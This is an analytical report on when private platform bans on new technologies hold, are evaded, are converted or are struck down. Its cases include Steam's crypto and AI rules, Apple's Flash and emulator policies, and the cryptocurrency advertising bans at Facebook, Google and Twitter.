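# When private platform bans on a new technology hold and when they collapse

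## What a platform ban is and how to tell whether it held

Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, refuses to sell games in which players can trade cryptocurrency or NFTs (tokens that record who owns a digital item on a blockchain, a shared public ledger). That rule dates from October 2021 and still stands. In 2023 Valve also rejected games with AI-generated content, but it stopped in January 2024, about half a year after a developer complained in public.

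Both were category bans, rules by which a private company bars a whole kind of technology or use. A store that removes one dishonest developer is punishing conduct, whereas a category ban applies to honest sellers too. Such a rule has force when the company runs a platform, a service that others must use to reach customers, such as an app store, an advertising network, a cloud service or a messaging app. The European Union regulates the largest platforms under its *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which counts a company as a "gatekeeper" if it has a significant and entrenched position and runs an "important gateway for business users to reach end users". The law presumes that a service is such a gateway once it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the Union. Europe Direct's public information page *What is the Digital Markets Act?* describes gatekeepers as able to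 act as "private rule-makers", a description that fits companies imposing category bans.

An outside supplier is a firm that can serve the same customers but is not covered by the ban. For instance, if Steam refuses a studio's blockchain game, the studio can offer the download on its own website, and so can its competitors.

A carve-out is an exception written or read into a ban. Valve's rule bans blockchain applications that "issue or allow exchange of cryptocurrencies or NFTs". GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, concluded from this wording that a game could still use a blockchain for other purposes, such as in-game objects tied to one player.

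A chokepoint is a service with so few substitutes that its refusal is hard to work around. Card payments are the standard example. Tusikov's chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* (2016) examines how Visa, MasterCard and PayPal withdrew their services from websites selling counterfeit goods. They did so under legally non-binding agreements that put into practice controversial parts of the Stop Online Piracy Act, a failed American bill. These firms control so much of the market that a site has trouble replacing them. Platforms depend on chokepoints too. Valve's *Onboarding*, its instructions for new developers, bars content that may break the rules of Valve's payment processors, card networks and banks, in particular "certain kinds of adult only content".

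### Who does the banning

In a gatekeeper ban, a platform shuts out other companies' products, as Apple did when it refused to allow Flash, once the common software for web video and animation, on the iPhone. The excluded sellers have a strong motive to fight and often a legal argument, since the gatekeeper may sell a competing product. The pressure therefore comes largely from courts and competition authorities, and its effect depends on the penalty. In January 2022 the Dutch competition authority demanded changes to the rules of Apple's App Store. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), a study of privacy on the iPhone, reports that Apple met the demands only in part and chose to pay €5 million a week, up to a ceiling of €50 million. A company of Apple's size could afford to pay that to keep a rule. Later pressure had more effect, and by 2025, according to *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments*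 (2025), Apple had to allow rival app stores.

In a supplier refusal, by contrast, a company declines to sell its own product for some use, as several companies did with facial recognition for the police. Competition law offers little basis for challenging this, because the refusal excludes no rivals and gives them a customer. Lost revenue wears down the company's resolve, as does the suspicion that the customer will buy elsewhere. If another supplier offers an equally good product, the refusal may change little except who gets paid.

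In a joint restraint, several competitors hold back together. The September 2026 pledges to slow frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time) belong in this group. If enough rivals join, a joint restraint removes the outside suppliers that undermine a lone refusal, but each member can then gain by breaking ranks, and the agreement itself may be illegal. Antitrust law guards against abuse of market power, the gatekeeper's problem, and also against agreements between competitors that harm customers. The Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia called collusion "the supreme evil of antitrust", a phrase that the economist Joseph Harrington quotes in Knowledge at Wharton's *Are Antitrust Officials Using a Flawed Framework to Find Cartels?*

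Cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to raise prices or cut output, are the best-studied joint restraints. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the empirical work and found that the average cartel lasts about five years, though durations cluster at two lengths, one shorter than the average and one longer. Cartels are only loosely comparable to safety pledges, because companies profit from staying in a cartel, while a pledge may only cost them money.

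### Four outcomes

A ban has held if the rule is still in force and has largely kept the technology off the platform. People have evaded a ban if the rule is still in force but the technology is widely used on the platform or nearby. A company has converted its ban if it has replaced the prohibition with conditions such as licences, labels or fees. A court or regulator has struck down a ban if it has ended the rule or stopped its enforcement. An American judge did this to an Apple store rule by ordering the company to let developers tell users about other ways to pay, though that rule was not aimed at a technology.

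Steam's treatment of AI content is a clear conversion. *Valve announces AI policy*, a notice from the British law firm Wiggin, dates the change to 10 January 2024. Developers now disclose how they used AI, and Valve releases most games that use it. According to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*, Valve still would not release adult-only sexual content that AI generates while the game is running. Conversions often seem to keep a small ban within the new conditions.

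The categories are rough because "largely" has no numerical threshold, so deciding whether a ban held or was evaded takes judgement. The outcome also depends on when and where the ban is assessed. A ban can hold for five years and then fail, and a regulator can end a rule in Europe that continues elsewhere.

### Three questions to keep apart

People who argue over whether a ban "worked" are often answering different questions: whether the rule is in force, whether it kept the technology out, or whether it served its stated aim.

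The text of a rule only partly shows whether it is in force. Valve publishes two lists of what developers may not sell, one in *Onboarding* and one in *Steam Direct*. Both include the blockchain rule, but only one includes the clause about payment processors, so a developer who read the other would miss it. The refusal of AI content was harder still to see from outside. It came to light because a developer said that Steam would not accept games made with AI, and Valve then explained that its review process was "a reflection of current copyright law and policies". A platform can therefore enforce a ban it hasn't published, or leave a rule on the page after staff have stopped applying it.

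Telling whether a ban kept a technology out requires numbers that the companies mostly don't publish. *Priorities for more effective tech regulation* (2023) points out that app stores enforce some data protection rules at scale but publish little about the number and nature of their decisions. Outsiders have to rely on developers' complaints, press reports and researchers' own counts. A ban that has been replaced by a disclosure rule can produce better figures than a ban in force, because sellers then have a reason to declare content they previously had a reason to hide. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) could report that share for October 2026 only because Valve requires the disclosure. Nobody has a comparable figure for undeclared AI content in the months when Valve was refusing it.

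Whether a ban achieved its stated aim needs a separate test. Valve tied its refusal of AI content to copyright, so the relevant measure is how much infringing material reached customers, not how many AI games did. Sometimes the platform states no aim. Valve's lists give no reason for the blockchain rule, and the explanation in Engadget's *Steam bans games that allow cryptocurrency and NFT trading* came from a studio affected by the rule. A ban that pushes these games to other websites succeeds if Valve wanted to keep token trading out of its own store, but it may do very little if Valve wanted to protect players in general.

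### Enforcement and evasion

Reviewing products before listing them is probably the strongest tool a platform has, because the seller earns nothing until the product passes. On Steam, a new developer signs a distribution agreement, proves its identity, pays $100 per product and waits 30 days before a first release. Valve's staff then run the game and look at its store page. For AI content, Valve's *Content Survey* sets out an extra step in which the developer describes its use of AI on a form and reviewers compare the answers with the game.

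The weakness of this review is that it depends on labour. Valve's instructions give one to five days for it. *Steam is drowning in new games, and Valve is dropping tougher restrictions* (Vivek, 2026) reported that by November 2026 a surge of submissions had pushed approval times to nearly two weeks, and that Valve was tightening its checks. A technology that makes products cheap to produce also overloads the people who inspect them. Review can also reach beyond the store. Apple requires a lighter check, called notarization, even for apps that users get elsewhere.

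Automated detection is cheaper. Software scans submissions, adverts or messages for signs of the banned technology, and can keep doing so after a product is on sale, but it finds only what its makers designed it to find. *Priorities for more effective tech regulation* judged the app stores' partly automated enforcement insufficient, given how many violations remained.

Contracts make the seller responsible for compliance. A developer on Steam promises that material it made with AI is neither illegal nor infringing, and Valve has grounds to act if that promise is false. According to *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, an interview published by the Swedish patent office (PRV), a developer who breaks the AI rules risks removal from the store or legal consequences. Contracts matter most in supplier refusals, where there may be no listing to review. The supplier sees the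 sale but may learn little about what the customer does with the product.

Lawsuits come last. They are slow and expensive, and the company has to identify the defendant and bring them before a court. A company is unlikely to sue every offender, so the few suits it brings are useful mainly for deterring others.

Sellers evade bans by exploiting the gaps in these tools. They may relabel a barred product as something the rules allow, or disable the barred feature during inspection. In *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025), an interview study of Chinese campaigns against apps that collect too much personal data, interviewees said that some app makers turned off the offending behaviour during a store's review and turned it back on after approval. Review before listing is vulnerable to this because it checks a product at one moment, and the product can change afterwards.

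A company can also get around a ban by keeping a harmless version in the store and putting the barred part on a website. A broad exception makes this easy because the store version then breaks no rule. Some sellers abandon the store entirely. Interviewees in the same study noted that makers of invasive Android apps could skip the stores by posting a download link online. Whether this counts against a ban depends on how many customers follow, and a platform that still reaches most of them can tolerate a good deal of evasion.

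Switching supplier is the simplest way to evade a ban and the hardest to stop, because the customer breaks no rule by doing it. It is the constant threat to supplier refusals. Gatekeepers face it less often, because their customers would have to leave the platform, and lose everything else they use on it, to get the one banned product.

### Which bans leave a record

The evidence on how these bans fare comes from nine cases between 2010 and December 2026. In each, one or more companies banned a whole kind of technology or use, and outsiders wrote enough about it to show what happened next, though the newest cases have only months of coverage. Some of the bans lasted and others collapsed. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows why including both matters.

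Scholars who studied a few fast-growing economies, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that all of them kept their labour movements under control and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on labour repression, compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982, and found no such link. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly on average. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. Someone who looked only at bans that held could make the same mistake, for example by crediting strict review when many failed bans had strict review too.

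Geddes's full remedy is to list every case and draw from the list at random. No such list of private bans exists. Companies have no reason to announce that they have stopped enforcing a rule, and reporters have nothing to write about when nobody contests one. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on technologies that states and firms chose not to pursue, describes a similar gap. It argues that restraint looks rarer than it was because abandoned projects end up as "obscure footnotes" and later observers tend to assume that the technology was never viable.

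For private bans the distortion could go either way, as Harrington's work on cartels helps to show. Authorities see only the cartels they catch. If cartels differ mainly in how likely they are to collapse, the stable ones last long enough to be found and the brief ones end unnoticed, so the average length of the known cases is too high. Under other assumptions it is too low. Harrington modelled how cartels form, end and are discovered, using American convictions of cartels that began between 1961 and 1984. The convicted cartels had lasted 5.8 years on average, close to the estimate for all cartels, including those never caught, which was probably between 5.2 and 6.8 years.

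That reassurance may not carry over to private bans. Prosecutors search for cartels, but private bans usually become known when someone complains, which favours bans that hurt a seller able to draw public attention. The nine cases probably include too many public fights and too few rules that lapsed within months or went unchallenged for a decade. Steam's refusal of AI content was nearly missed in this way. If the developer who complained in 2023 had kept quiet, Valve's announcement the following January might have looked like new rules for AI games, with no ban before them.

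## Apple's bans on Flash, converted apps and game streaming

Apple's 2010 dispute with Adobe is much better documented than Steam's first refusals of AI content, because the heads of Apple and Adobe argued in public. One of Apple's two bans kept Adobe's Flash Player out of the iPhone's web browser, and it was still in place when Adobe discontinued Flash. The other barred apps that developers had written with other companies' tools, including Flash, and then converted for the iPhone. Apple dropped it after five months.

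### What Flash was for

The web of 1995 was all about text, Adobe (2010) recalled in a comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities. Flash added movement through a plug-in, a program that a browser loads to show content it cannot show by itself. According to *Caught in the Game* (2023), a history of browser games, FutureWave Software made the first version in 1996, and Adobe acquired Flash when it bought Macromedia in 2005. Designers first used Flash for animation, and games appeared once it had a scripting language. The authoring tools required little programming, so small independent developers could make games and upload them to sites such as Newgrounds.

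Websites also used Flash for video, because browsers had no common way of playing it and most PCs had the plug-in. A site could publish a video once and expect it to play. By 2010, Adobe put Flash's share of web video at 75%. On an iPhone, a page that offered only Flash showed a gap where the video or game should have been.

### The plug-in ban and section 3.3.1

Flash Player fetches a program from a website and translates it into instructions for the processor while it runs. Apple did not allow that on the iPhone, as the game designer Koster noted in *Flash comes to the iPhone* in October 2009. Adobe planned to get round this in its next authoring software, Flash Professional CS5, by translating programs in advance, which Koster called "a nice end-run around Apple". A developer could then turn a Flash game into an ordinary iPhone app that did not need Flash Player and submit it to the App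 Store.

Apple closed that route on 8 April 2010, shortly before Adobe released CS5, by changing section 3.3.1 of the licence that iPhone developers must accept. The old section was one sentence that limited developers to the system functions Apple documents. The blogger Gruber (2010) printed the addition, which required apps to be "originally written in Objective-C, C, C++, or JavaScript" and prohibited those that linked to Apple's system functions "through an intermediary translation or compatibility layer or tool".

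Gruber thought Apple could hardly have been clearer if it had named Flash CS5. The rule also excluded MonoTouch, which turned programs written in Microsoft's C# language into iPhone apps. It was unclear whether the wording covered Unity, a popular tool for making games, because Unity produced Objective-C files that Apple's own software then processed. Part of the difficulty was the word "originally", which concerned how a developer had written an app, while reviewers saw only the finished app. Gruber understood that Apple could recognise Flash apps from the files inside them, but he was less sure it could recognise apps made with other tools.

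### Jobs's reasons and Adobe's reply

On 29 April Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, published an open letter called "Thoughts on Flash", which AppleInsider's *Steve Jobs slams Adobe Flash as unfit for modern era* reprints in full. He gave six reasons, and five of them bore mainly on the plug-in:

- Adobe alone controlled Flash, whereas Apple wanted open standards on the web.
- iPhone users were missing little, because almost all the video in Flash also existed in H.264, a format the phone could play.
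- Flash had a poor security record and was the main reason Macs crashed, and Adobe had repeatedly postponed its smartphone version.
- H.264 video, which a phone's own chip can decode, played for up to ten hours on an iPhone. Video that software had to decode, as on most Flash sites, drained the battery in under five.
- Many Flash sites depended on a hovering mouse pointer, and a touch screen has none.

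Jobs called his sixth reason, which concerned apps, the most important. He argued that developers who relied on another company's tool could use a new iPhone feature only when that company chose to support it, and that a tool for several kinds of phone might support only the features they all shared. He wrote that Adobe had taken almost ten years to fully adopt the Mac's then-current operating system.

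Jobs's claim about video was generous. In January 2010, only 10% of web video could play in HTML5, the new version of the web's page language, which lets browsers show video without a plug-in, according to a survey of 33,000 sources by the video company MeFeedia, reported in MediaPost's *Most Web Video Is HTML5-Ready*. Jobs could count YouTube, which had an estimated 40% of web video, because Apple put a YouTube app on every iPhone. He conceded that Apple's devices couldn't run Flash games, but answered that the App Store offered over 50,000 games and entertainment titles. Apple took 30% of the price of the paid titles and earned nothing from free Flash games on websites, so his insistence that the decision was based on technology and not business is hard to fully accept.

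Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, replied the same day. His main evidence, reported in InformationWeek's *Adobe CEO Calls Jobs' Flash Complaint 'Smokescreen'*, was that Apple had already accepted over 100 apps made with Adobe's tools. Two weeks later Adobe's founders wrote in a letter, covered in Los Angeles Times' *Adobe fires back at Apple with letter on ‘open markets’* (2010), that no company "should dictate what you can create, how you create it". Adobe's claim that Flash was open was weaker. David Wadhwani, an Adobe vice-president, told the newspaper that parts of the Flash source code were public but conceded that Adobe generated virtually all the new features.

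Adobe had given up on the iPhone before Jobs wrote his letter. On 20 April, Mike Chambers, who worked on Flash at Adobe, announced that the company would ship the converter but did not plan to invest further in it. Chambers (2010), in *On Adobe Flash CS5 and iPhone Applications*, advised developers to expect Apple to remove their existing apps and pointed them to Android, Google's rival phone system.

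### Apple drops one ban and keeps the other

On 9 September 2010 Apple (2010) announced that it was lifting all restrictions on development tools, "as long as the resulting apps do not download any code". Apple had abandoned Jobs's most important reason a little over four months after he gave it. The next day, *Update on Flash and iPhone development* (Chambers, 2010) reported that Adobe was resuming work on its converter.

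Apple had replaced the ban with a condition, which still excluded Flash Player because it works by downloading and running code. The condition also explains why Apple could accept a converted Flash game but not the same game on a web page. Apple's staff could inspect the app before anyone installed it, whereas the web page could change at any moment.

Adobe released Flash Player for Android in 2010 but stopped developing it for mobile browsers on 9 November 2011. It continued to support packaging Flash programs as apps for app stores, including Apple's, according to the announcement reprinted in iClarified's *Adobe Officially Kills Flash for Mobile Devices* (2011). In July 2017, Adobe announced in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* that it would drop Flash altogether at the end of 2020. It ended support on 31 December 2020 and blocked Flash content from running in the player from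 12 January 2021, according to Adobe (2021). The iPhone's browser had never run Flash, so Apple's ban on the plug-in held.

### Why the two bans ended differently

Regulators took an interest in section 3.3.1 within weeks. In early May, Computerworld's *DOJ, FTC decline comment on Apple antitrust report* (2010) relayed a newspaper story that the FTC and the Department of Justice were arguing over which of them would investigate it. On 12 June, the Wall Street Journal's *Apple's Mobile Rules To Get FTC Scrutiny* (Catan, 2010) reported, citing unnamed people, that the FTC would look into Apple's practices. The FTC declined to comment. In August it refused to release Adobe's complaint because disclosure might interfere with law enforcement, and Engadget's *FTC denies request for documents on Adobe complaint* (2010) described the refusal as a strong sign that an inquiry was under way.

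The European Commission (2010) announced on 25 September that it intended to close a preliminary investigation because Apple had relaxed the rule. The Commission had worried that forcing developers to use Apple's own tools could shut out competition from other companies' devices, according to the full statement reprinted in MacDailyNews' *EU closes antitrust investigation into Apple's iPhone policies* (2010). Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, said the case showed that the Commission could get "swift results" without opening formal proceedings. Apple had avoided a possible fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover, the German broadcaster DW noted. European authorities later issued formal orders over WhatsApp's ban on other companies' AI assistants.

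In its statement, Apple credited developers' feedback and did not mention regulators. Apple and the regulators each had reason to favour their own account, but one detail supports the regulators' version. On the same day, Apple loosened section 3.3.9, which restricted the data that apps could send to advertising companies. Google had complained in June that Apple's new rules could stop it selling adverts inside iPhone apps. In one announcement, then, Apple eased the two rules that large rivals were fighting. The Commission had not investigated the plug-in ban.

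Developers also gave Apple reason to reverse the ban. The App Store already held hundreds of games made with Unity, some of them best-sellers. *Steve Jobs’ Response*, a post on the developer blog Tao Effect, pointed out that Apple would have to pull good apps or ignore its own rule. The clause had also alarmed the magazine publisher Condé Nast, which had planned to use Adobe's converter. Developers and publishers made the iPhone attractive, and they could take their work to other platforms. Reuters' *Apple Software Developers Get Relaxed Guidelines* (2010) reported the reversal in the context of growing competition from Google. Pressure from developers and regulators came in the same months, so nobody can say which would have been enough alone.

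The plug-in ban hurt website owners instead, but they could soon switch to HTML5 video. MeFeedia found that the share of web video playable in HTML5 rose to 54% by October 2010 and 63% by February 2011. In its October update, excerpted in Aphelis' *Growth of HTML5 video available on the web*, MeFeedia attributed the growth to mobile devices. HTML5 video barely existed when Apple first shipped the iPhone without Flash in 2007. It spread largely because sites wanted to reach Apple's customers, so a platform with enough desirable customers can help to create the substitute that its ban depends on. Makers of converted apps had no comparable substitute, since their alternative was to rewrite the app.

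Apple also controlled what iPhone owners could install, and a comparison with the Mac shows how much that mattered. In 2010 Apple stopped pre-installing Flash on Macs (Krebs on Security, 2017), but owners could still install it themselves, and Safari ran it until version 14 in September 2020. iPhone owners could not install it. Apple disliked Flash on both devices, but Flash lasted ten years longer on the Mac, where users could overrule the company.

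### Whether Apple killed Flash

*Caught in the Game* attributes Flash's long decline partly to smartphones, especially the iPhone, which did not run it. Adobe's 2011 explanation gives that account some support. Flash was valuable because it worked everywhere, and Chambers (2011), in *Clarifications on Flash Player for Mobile Browsers, the Flash Platform*, wrote that it could never achieve that reach on phones while Apple kept it off the iPhone. Sites that wanted iPhone visitors had to build an HTML5 version anyway, so building a second version in Flash was wasted effort.

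Chambers gave other reasons that had little to do with Apple's ban. People looked for games in app stores rather than on web pages. Adobe also had to adapt Flash Player to each combination of phone, chip and operating system, and this work grew with every new device. Flash also failed on Android, which allowed it, and this suggests that Apple's ban was not the only cause. Android is an imperfect test, though, because Apple's refusal had already made the Android version less valuable to website owners.

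Chambers also described a longer cycle in which Flash would introduce a feature, browsers would copy it, and Flash would move on to the next one. By 2011 browsers were copying faster. On that account, Flash was always going to lose its old uses eventually.

Flash's long survival on PCs shows the limits of Apple's influence. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reports that 80% of desktop Chrome users still visited a site with Flash each day in 2014, four years after Jobs's letter. By 2017 the share was 17%, but Google had been restricting Flash during that time. In 2016 its *Flash and Chrome* announced that Chrome would block Flash that ran in the background for jobs such as counting visitors. Background Flash made up more than 90% of Flash on the web, so the 80% figure overstates how many people were still watching or playing anything in Flash.

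Apple's ban probably ended Flash's chances on phones and hastened its end on PCs, but browsers were already replacing Flash. The ban would have been much harder to sustain against a technology that was still improving faster than its rivals.

### Game streaming and console emulators

Apple's rule about code it could not inspect also caused its next dispute, over game streaming. The game runs on a company's servers, and the phone receives only video. In August 2020 Microsoft stopped testing its streaming service on iPhones. Apple said it could not review each game in a streaming catalogue. The next month Apple agreed to allow streaming services if they submitted each game as a separate app. Microsoft objected that film and music services did not have to do this for each film or song.

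Between late 2020 and 2021, Amazon, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft got around the ban by bringing game streaming to the iPhone through Safari, which let them avoid App Store review. Their services used the open web standards that Jobs had recommended in place of Flash. However, a web page was harder to find than an app and less convenient to use.

On 25 January 2024 Apple began allowing a single app to stream a whole catalogue of games, anywhere in the world. On the same day it published its plan for complying with the Digital Markets Act, which required it to admit rival app stores in the European Union. Apple was also under pressure in Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority had opened an investigation into mobile browsers and cloud gaming in November 2022. Apple persuaded a tribunal to halt the investigation, but the Court of Appeal revived it, and work resumed in January 2024.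 The authority later decided that it need not act on cloud gaming, citing Apple's change as one reason. Microsoft, however, told the authority in 2024 that Apple's payment rules still made a proper iPhone app impractical.

On 5 April 2024 Apple also began allowing emulators, which imitate old games consoles so that their games run on other machines. Apple had long kept them out of its store, and the developer Riley Testut had spent years distributing one through a workaround that let people install apps without Apple's approval. On 17 April his new emulator, Delta, appeared in Apple's store and soon topped its charts. In the European Union he released it through his own rival store, AltStore PAL, which opened that day. Apple never said that the threat of rival stores prompted the change, but the timing makes it likely. If emulators were about to become a competing store's main attraction,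 continuing to refuse them would have helped that store. Apple applied the new rule worldwide, although the Digital Markets Act binds it only in the European Union.

Apple still did not let emulators in its store translate a game's code while it ran, the same kind of restriction that had kept Flash Player off the iPhone. The makers of Dolphin, which imitates Nintendo's GameCube and Wii, said in 2024 that without such translation their program would run too slowly to be worth submitting.

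## The bans on cryptocurrency advertising

Companies that sell advertising have less to examine than Apple's staff, who could run a converted game before deciding whether to sell it. They usually see only a picture, a few words and a link to someone else's website. In early 2018 Facebook, Google and Twitter all barred most cryptocurrency adverts, and Facebook admitted that it was still learning to tell the deceptive ones from the rest. By the end of that year Facebook and Google were again selling adverts to some cryptocurrency companies. The kind of fraudulent adverts that had prompted the bans kept appearing throughout.

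### The coin boom and the three bans

In an initial coin offering, or ICO, a company raises money by selling the public a new digital token, often before building the product that would use the token. ICOs boomed in 2017 as the price of bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, soared, and many buyers hoped to resell their tokens for more. A seller needed little more than a website and a description of the project. Few published the kind of accounts and warnings that companies selling shares must legally publish, and some took the money and disappeared. China and South Korea prohibited ICOs in September 2017. Early in 2018, the total value of all cryptocurrencies fell from $835 billion to $276 billion in about a month, according to Fox Business' *Google Joins Facebook in Banning Cryptocurrency and ICO Ads* (2018).

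Facebook acted first, on 30 January 2018. It barred adverts for financial products "frequently associated with misleading or deceptive promotional practices", naming ICOs, cryptocurrency and binary options (SecurityBrief, *Facebook says 'no more'*). Binary options are bets on whether a price will rise or fall by a set time. One of Facebook's examples of a forbidden advert was "Use your retirement funds to buy Bitcoin!" The company called the rule "intentionally broad" while it worked out which adverts were deceptive, and it knew the rule would shut out honest sellers too (Davies, 2018, *Facebook Is Banning All Ads Promoting Cryptocurrencies*). It also conceded that it might not catch every forbidden advert and asked users to report them (Marketing Dive).

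Google announced on 14 March that it would ban cryptocurrency advertising from June. The ban, set out in Google's *Financial Services* (2018), covered initial coin offerings, exchanges (where people trade coins), wallets (which hold the keys to them) and trading advice. Scott Spencer of Google said that the company could not predict the future but had "seen enough consumer harm or potential for consumer harm" to be extremely cautious, according to Manatt's *Cryptocurrency Pays the Price for Alleged Harm With Ad Ban*. Gizmodo Australia estimated that Google and Facebook together controlled 60 to 70% of online advertising, so an advertiser refused by both lost access to most of the market.

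Twitter followed on 26 March, prohibiting adverts for ICOs and token sales. Its statement, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter joins Facebook, Google in banning crypto sale ads*, cited their association with "deception and fraud". Twitter's ban was narrower. According to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter bans most advertising related to cryptocurrencies* (2018), exchanges and wallet companies could still advertise if they were listed on a major stock market, and exchanges in Japan could instead qualify by registering with the national regulator. Fortune (2018) noted that the stock market test excluded Coinbase, the largest American exchange, but presumably admitted Square, Twitter's sister company, which sold bitcoin through its Cash app.

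### From ban to licence check

Facebook's complete ban lasted less than five months. Rob Leathern, the product director who had announced it, wrote in *Updates to Our Prohibited Financial Products and Services Policy* that from 26 June 2018 companies could apply for approval to advertise cryptocurrency. Applicants had to tell Facebook about any licences they held, whether they traded on a stock exchange, and other background information. Ads for ICOs and binary options remained banned.

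Google began to relax its ban about four months after it took effect. Its *Update to Financial products and services policy (October 2018)* (2018) opened advertising to regulated exchanges in the United States and Japan if Google had certified them for the country concerned. According to Search Engine Journal, Facebook stopped requiring approval in 2019 for adverts about blockchain news, education and events.

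Google and Facebook relaxed their rules further in 2021. Google's *Update to Financial products and services policy (June 2021)* (2021) allowed American wallet companies as well as exchanges to advertise from August. Applicants needed either a bank charter or registration with both a state and FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering office. Google revoked all its earlier certificates for exchanges, so they had to apply again. In December Meta, Facebook's parent company, raised the number of licences it accepted from three to 27. Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Relaxes Cryptocurrency Advertising Requirements* quotes Meta's explanation that governments were "setting clearer rules for their industry".

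By 2026 both companies had detailed rules. Google's *Cryptocurrencies and related products* lets anyone advertise mining hardware, tax services and some blockchain games of the kind that Steam refuses to sell. To advertise, exchanges and software wallets need a certificate from Google and a licence from a regulator that Google names for each country. Google still bans ads for ICOs, cryptocurrency loans and trading signals everywhere. Meta's *Cryptocurrency products and services* requires written permission and a licence or registration from one of 27 countries and territories.

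### Why a licence could replace the ban

When Facebook imposed its ban, it promised to revisit the rule "as our signals improve". A licence was a better signal than anything a reviewer could find in the advert, because a government agency had already looked at the company and the platform could check the licence without judging whether a particular coin was a swindle.

Google already required government licences for sellers of other risky products. In the 2018 notice that banned cryptocurrency adverts, it let companies advertise contracts for difference if the local financial authority had licensed them. These contracts pay out on the movement of a price without the customer owning the asset. Few governments licensed cryptocurrency companies at the time, which probably helps explain why Google banned cryptocurrency adverts but certified sellers of contracts for difference. When governments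 created cryptocurrency licences, Google gradually adopted them. It admitted Swiss exchanges in September 2024, British ones in January 2025 and Argentine ones in September 2025, each time naming a national regulator (PPC Land, 2026).

PPC Land argues that Google's policy has become a "downstream reflection of financial regulation", and the 2026 changes support this. Google's *Updates to Cryptocurrency Advertising Policy in France (July 2026)* (2026) ended acceptance of the French national registration and required authorisation under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation instead. The change took effect on the date that the transition period under French law ended. Google applied the same requirement to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway from August.

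Google relaxed its 2018 ban one country and one product at a time, where it found a regulator whose judgement it could rely on. Exchanges and wallet companies still can't advertise in countries that Google hasn't listed, and ICO sellers still can't advertise anywhere.

That judgement may be worth little, because licences prove different things. Meta accepts registration with FinCEN alone, whereas Google also requires a state registration. FinCEN registration subjects a company to rules against money laundering, but it does not certify that the company treats its customers fairly.

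### Lost revenue and Facebook's own coin

Facebook and Google earn most of their money from advertising, so lost revenue could instead explain the reversals. The openings of 2021 came during another cryptocurrency boom, when exchanges had plenty to spend. But Facebook first relaxed its ban in June 2018, after the market had crashed, and Google kept ICOs out through the later boom. Neither company seems to have disclosed what its ban cost. The licence rules also admitted established companies, which tend to have the largest budgets, so a platform might have chosen much the same policy whether it cared only about revenue or only about fraud.

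Facebook's plans for its own digital currency may have influenced one change to its rules. It exempted blockchain news and events from approval shortly before it announced Libra, later renamed Diem, in June 2019. The coin explains little else, because the approval scheme was already a year old by then and Google, which had no coin to promote, made similar changes. Diem had stalled by the time Meta lengthened its list of licences in December 2021, as Blockworks' *Facebook Parent Meta Reverses Crypto Ad Ban* noted.

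### What happened to prices and coin sales

No published study seems to have measured how the advertising bans affected coin sales or prices, and press reports from the time are weak evidence. *Twitter bans crytocurrency ads on fraud fears* (2018), a news agency story, attributed bitcoin's fall below $8,000 to Twitter's announcement. After Google's announcement, Fortune's *Google Will Ban Online Ads for Cryptocurrencies and Initial Coin Offerings* (2018) reported that bitcoin was little changed at $9,099, while Digiday's *‘Not a deal breaker’* reported that it had tumbled below $9,000. The International Monetary Fund called for a worldwide crackdown in the same week, and prices had been falling since January.

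Digiday expected the bans to make little difference to ICOs. A test of this would compare coin sales that relied on Facebook and Google adverts with sales that reached buyers in other ways, before and after the bans. The collapse of the ICO market in 2018 can't show whether the bans had much effect, because falling prices would have put off buyers anyway.

### The scam adverts that remained

A licence check applies only to advertisers who admit to selling cryptocurrency. A scammer can open an account under a false name, promise an easy income without mentioning coins, or spell bitcoin with a zero. There seems to be no public count of adverts that got through with altered spellings, but there is much better evidence on investment scams in general.

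In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in late 2025 (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but gave no corrected figure. The estimate covered fake shops, illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as investment fraud, so cryptocurrency's share is unknown.

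Meta's software often flagged the fraud, but the company banned an advertiser only when the software rated fraud at least 95% certain. It charged other suspected advertisers more for their adverts. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said that this was not a hard limit. Staff also found that an account posing as Canada's prime minister had bought $250,000 of fraudulent cryptocurrency adverts, and one employee noted that current policies would not flag it. Meta said it had removed the adverts for other reasons.

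Horwitz tested the ban in November 2025. He made adverts that showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man and offered a 10% weekly return. He told three advertising agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules, and each set him up with an account for $30 or less. The accounts belonged to large Chinese agencies, which were among Meta's best customers, and Meta left their adverts running until a human had reviewed them. His adverts ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. When he tried without an agency, Meta's software enforced the ban and shut his adverts down at once.

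Meta's advertising tool also offered to improve Horwitz's adverts, suggesting lines including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" This is relevant to a class action from September 2026 in which three Americans allege that Meta helped to create and target fraudulent cryptocurrency adverts (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*).

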